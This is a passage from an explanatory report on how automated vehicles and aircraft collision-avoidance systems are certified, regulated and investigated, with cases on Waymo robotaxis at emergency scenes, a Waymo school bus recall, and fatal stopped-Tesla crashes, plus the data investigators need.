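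So the safety case rested mainly on simulation, and the flights tested whether the simulation was realistic and the alerts acceptable.

Understanding the logic also mattered, but only to a limited extent. Two standards organisations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, ran committees that included regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and unions of pilots and air traffic controllers. The designers regularly presented the design and its results, and other groups often ran their own evaluations. Once the committees agreed, they published a standard that contains the logic as program code, so an outside expert can run it on a disputed encounter. This is more useful than a summary of how the logic works.

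Aviation authorities then turned the standard into instructions for manufacturers, who also need approval to install the equipment on each type of aircraft. The table made the manufacturers' work easier because they could look up values instead of translating a complex set of rules into code.

Katz and colleagues mention no requirement that the system explain individual advisories. Pilots and air traffic controllers receive training and booklets on how the system works, its limits and how to respond to its advisories. If a resolution advisory conflicts with an instruction from air traffic control, pilots must follow the advisory. Once controllers know that an aircraft is responding to an advisory, they must stop giving it instructions to separate it from other aircraft. These procedures resolve the kind of conflict that the Tupolev's crew faced over Überlingen, without giving crews a reason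 for the advisory.

Checking continues after a system enters service. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast every resolution advisory, along with information about the intruder aircraft, and regulators and researchers collect these reports. The TCAS reports showed that its logic did not suit the structure of the airspace well, which helped the designers of ACAS X avoid many unwanted alerts.

Katz and colleagues expect systems that contain neural networks to need new certification processes. ACAS X is still a useful precedent because it shows that regulators will accept logic too large to read if they can run, test and monitor it. It is a weaker precedent for a network that learned to drive from recordings, since nobody has written down the costs and probabilities its choices should reflect.

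### What the rules ask for

Few rules require a vehicle to explain why it took a particular action, though more require records or test results. The main US reporting rule for automated cars is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. The table compares it with the main European and international texts.

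| Text | Explanations | Records | Tests and other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024), high-risk systems | Output that users can interpret, and reasons for some decisions about individuals | Automatic event logs | Risk management, accuracy and robustness |
| EU Aviation Safety Agency's machine learning guidance (2024) | For crews in flight, and for engineers and investigators | Data for analysis after a flight | Evidence about the training data and the trained model |
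| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | None for single driving decisions | Events with times | Audits, track tests and road tests |
| IEEE 7001 (2021), a voluntary standard | On request, at its higher levels | Recordings for investigators | Design documents for certifiers |
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order (2025) | A written account of the crash | Crash reports | None |

The AI Act's transparency duties do not apply directly to cars and drones, although the Act looks like the strictest of these. Both remain under existing vehicle and aviation law, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when writing new rules under those laws. The Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision is meant for matters such as hiring and credit, not a car's braking.

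The Act's dates are also not fully settled. Under the 2024 text, the duties for listed high-risk uses apply from August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A developer therefore needs the amended text to know which date applies.

The aviation agency's guidance most closely matches the methods for explaining single decisions, because it covers what a crew needs to know and when. But it is not binding, and it applies to systems that assist people or work with them, not those that act without supervision. The agency proposed more formal specifications in November 2025.

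UN Regulation 157 requires a car to record when its automated driving system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. Some entries include a coded reason, such as an unresponsive driver. An investigator could learn from this record that an emergency manoeuvre began at 14:03, but not what the car had detected. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, still a draft in early 2026, relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

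IEEE 7001 grades transparency from 0 to 5, separately for groups such as users, certifiers and accident investigators. At level 3 for users, the system can briefly explain its latest action on request. At level 4, it can also answer questions about what it would do in a given situation. Buyers and regulators can use the standard to specify how much explanation they want. They should also ask for a fidelity report, which shows how closely the explanations match the system's actual decision process, because a fluent explanation can be false.

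NHTSA's order covers crashes in which an automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Companies must report the most serious crashes, including all fatal ones, within five days. A company that fails to report fully or truthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The order helps NHTSA decide which crashes to investigate, but its report form is not a substitute for the vehicle's own data.

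### Driverless cars at emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police, firefighters and ambulances. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked emergency vehicles, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The letter names no company, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026) connects it with Waymo, which has the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States. A TechCrunch investigation had found at least six incidents in which emergency workers had to take control of a Waymo car, one of them during the response to a mass shooting.

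NHTSA asked the developers to present solutions in meetings that it planned to schedule by the end of the month. It did not ask for logs or an explanation of any incident. The letter specifies no penalty for failing to offer a solution, though NHTSA warned that it would use its enforcement powers against developers that did not address significant safety problems.

A regulator can reasonably insist on a result without saying how to get it. But the developer still has to know why the cars fail, because the same behaviour can have several causes:

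- The perception system did not detect the flashing lights.
- It detected them but mistook the scene for ordinary roadworks.
- It recognised an emergency, but the planner chose a path through it anyway.
- The car was unsure what to do and stopped, which avoided a collision but blocked an ambulance.

More training images might fix the first problem. They would do nothing for the last, where the car needs a better fallback than stopping.

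NHTSA also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Developers should report results for these scenes separately, as in a fidelity report.

NHTSA's plans also suggest a focus on testing. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency has begun work on performance standards for automated vehicles, which would have to be objective under US vehicle safety law. It is also drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017.

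A convincing account of a fault and its fix is not enough, as Waymo's school bus recall shows. Waymo issued the software recall after its cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo said the corrected software was fully in place by 17 November 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo's stated completion date. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

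The count alone does not show whether the fix reduced the rate of incidents, because the cars may have driven more miles afterwards and people may have become more likely to report incidents. NHTSA would need the number of encounters with stopped buses before and after the change to compare the rates. But the later incidents show that the fix did not remove the problem, however well Waymo understood the original fault.

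### Two Teslas that stopped on freeways

At about 9:25 pm on 6 October 2025, a Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre eastbound lane of Interstate 4 in Florida when a truck hit it and pushed it into a second truck. The Tesla's driver died. Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know why the car had stopped. On 31 October, just after 3 am, a pickup truck hit another Model 3 that had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and the Tesla's driver also died.

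In August 2026, the news site Electrek matched both crashes to reports that Tesla had filed under NHTSA's order. The public version of the Florida report lists the car's speed as 0 mph and its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged", according to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, found the same entries for the Arizona crash. The Florida match is good because the place, month, model and fatal outcome agree and the recorded time is within minutes of the police estimate.

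Tesla had redacted the narrative of each crash, the software version, and whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for. These are the only three fields that NHTSA lets companies claim as confidential business information. The public cannot see the redacted fields, but NHTSA still receives the full report and can reject the claim. Electrek reports that Tesla redacts the same fields in 99.9% of its crash reports, so little can be inferred about these two crashes from the redactions.

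The hidden narratives may not explain why the cars stopped, either. A company can describe the events of a crash without identifying their cause.

The "Verified Engaged" entry also does not establish that the system stopped the car. Under the order's definition, a system counts as engaged if it was active at any time from 30 seconds before the crash, or even if someone tried and failed to switch it on. Electrek suggests phantom braking, where a car brakes for an obstacle that is not there, but accepts that a medical emergency could also explain the Florida crash. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* adds that the drivers may have fallen asleep, after which the system stopped the cars.

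The vehicle's data could help to separate these possibilities:

| Possible reason for stopping | What the records might show |
|---|---|
| Phantom braking | The system braked for a detected obstacle that does not appear in the video |
| Unresponsive driver | Repeated warnings without a response, then a gradual stop |
| Driver's own action | Pressure on the brake pedal before the car stopped |
| Mechanical or electrical fault | A fault code or loss of power before the car slowed down |

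Tesla indicated in the Florida filing that it holds data from the car's event recorder and remote monitoring. Electrek argues that these data would answer the question, but they could do so only if they cover the minutes before the stop and show what the system had detected.

The US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) supports NHTSA's plan to extend the reporting programme but objects to redacting the narratives, because they can help the public and safety researchers understand how a crash occurred. Companies have trade secrets to protect, but NHTSA instructs them to limit confidentiality claims to the specific information that qualifies, and a statement such as "the driver pressed the brake" seems unlikely to be a trade secret.

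Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the Dutch regulator approved Tesla's supervised self-driving system in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, and sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. Outsiders therefore cannot check the reasoning behind the approval. By contrast, the standard that regulators relied on for ACAS X includes the system's decision logic.

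### What an investigator needs to answer "why"

Ordinary logs helped establish what happened in earlier Tesla crashes. After one car hit a truck, Tesla gave investigators the car's speed, pedal and steering positions, cruise control state, motor torque, and the presence and distance of any vehicle ahead. The data covered about six minutes before the crash, according to an NHTSA presentation (2018). Investigators also measured how far away a driver could have seen the truck. The top came into view at 1,417 feet and the whole truck at 961 feet, about 15 and 10 seconds away at 65 mph.

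That comparison can show that a driver had time to react, but not whether the car's sensors detected the truck or how the software classified it.

Another record, from a fatal crash in California, supports a fuller explanation. IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives the sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
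|---|---|
| 8 | The car followed another vehicle at about 65 mph, with cruise control set to 75 |
| 7 | It began to steer left into the paved area between the lane and an exit ramp |
| 6 | From this point on, it detected no hands on the wheel |
| 4 | It was no longer following a vehicle |
| 3 | It accelerated from 62 mph, and reached about 71 before it hit the barrier |

The cruise control sped up towards its setting of 75 because there was no vehicle ahead to limit its speed. The steering is harder to explain, because this sequence does not include the car's estimate of the lane's position. The NTSB also found that the crash cushion in front of the barrier was already damaged and out of service, so an investigation of why the driver died has to cover the road as well as the car.

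To explain a decision by a neural controller, an investigator would ideally have all of the following:

| Question | Records and models needed |
|---|---|
| What did the vehicle do? | Speed, steering, braking and position, with accurate times |
| Who or what was in control? | Changes of mode, the driver's inputs, and any warnings |
| What did the system detect? | Sensor recordings, plus the objects it identified and their probabilities |
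| Why did it choose this action? | The scores for each option, the action the policy proposed, and any change by a shield or backup system |
| Would another action have helped? | The exact software version, a simulator that reproduces the crash, and a model of how other people would have responded |

The fourth row is easy to overlook. In the MIT and Motional study, no one could have told from a log of the car's movements alone that the backup braking system, rather than the neural network, had stopped the car for the cyclist.

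The item in the last row makes causal methods possible. An updated version of the software may behave differently, so the company has to preserve the version that was running during the crash. If the investigator has only a surrogate, its fidelity in situations like the crash matters much more than its overall fidelity score.

Storing everything would take a lot of memory and record people in the street, so a vehicle could keep detailed data only around crashes, sudden stops and interventions. Unexplained stops must also trigger saving. Otherwise, if a car stopped and was later hit, it might save the seconds before the collision but delete those before it stopped.

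Even simple records need checking, since companies sometimes listed driver-assistance systems as fully automated, or vice versa, in earlier crash reports. NHTSA is working with them to correct the data.

### Checking driving against machine-readable traffic law

Some companies propose translating traffic law into rules that a computer can check while a car drives. *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving* (Larkin, 2026) describes a demonstration by Oxford Semantic Technologies, which Samsung owns, and Ignite, a software venture of the car parts supplier FORVIA HELLA. The demonstration uses RDFox, Oxford Semantic Technologies' program for drawing conclusions from facts and written rules. According to the article, the result is "deterministic evidence" of why a vehicle made every decision.

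Both companies would benefit if regulators asked for this kind of evidence, and the article is largely promotional, but the useful part of the idea does not depend on their product. Suppose a rule requires a car to always stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. A program can check this on every journey and report the time and place of each violation and the rule the car broke. Engineers could also run the same check on millions of simulated journeys before releasing a software update.

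The claim about explaining every decision is overstated, because a rule checker can show that an action was legal but, like a shield, cannot explain why the neural network chose that action over other legal ones.

The check also depends on perception. If the car fails to detect the bus, the program has no record of a bus and finds no violation. Investigators can help locate the fault by running the check twice, once on what the car recorded and once on what people can see in the video. If only the second check finds a violation, the perception system probably missed the bus. If both do, the car detected the bus and drove on, so the fault is more likely to be in its planning or control. A "deterministic" verdict leaves out the uncertainty in the first check unless it includes the detector's probabilities, as the drone system ProMis does for its uncertain map.

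Some laws are hard to translate. A rule that drivers must keep a "reasonable" distance gives no number, so an engineer has to choose one, and someone has to decide whether that choice is a fair reading of the law. Rules can also conflict, as when a car can let an ambulance through only by crossing a solid line, or when a police officer waves a car through a red light. Such conflicts are common at the emergency scenes that concern NHTSA. Regulators could make the approach more credible by publishing the translated rules and a set of test cases with agreed answers, so that courts, carmakers and competing software suppliers could check them.
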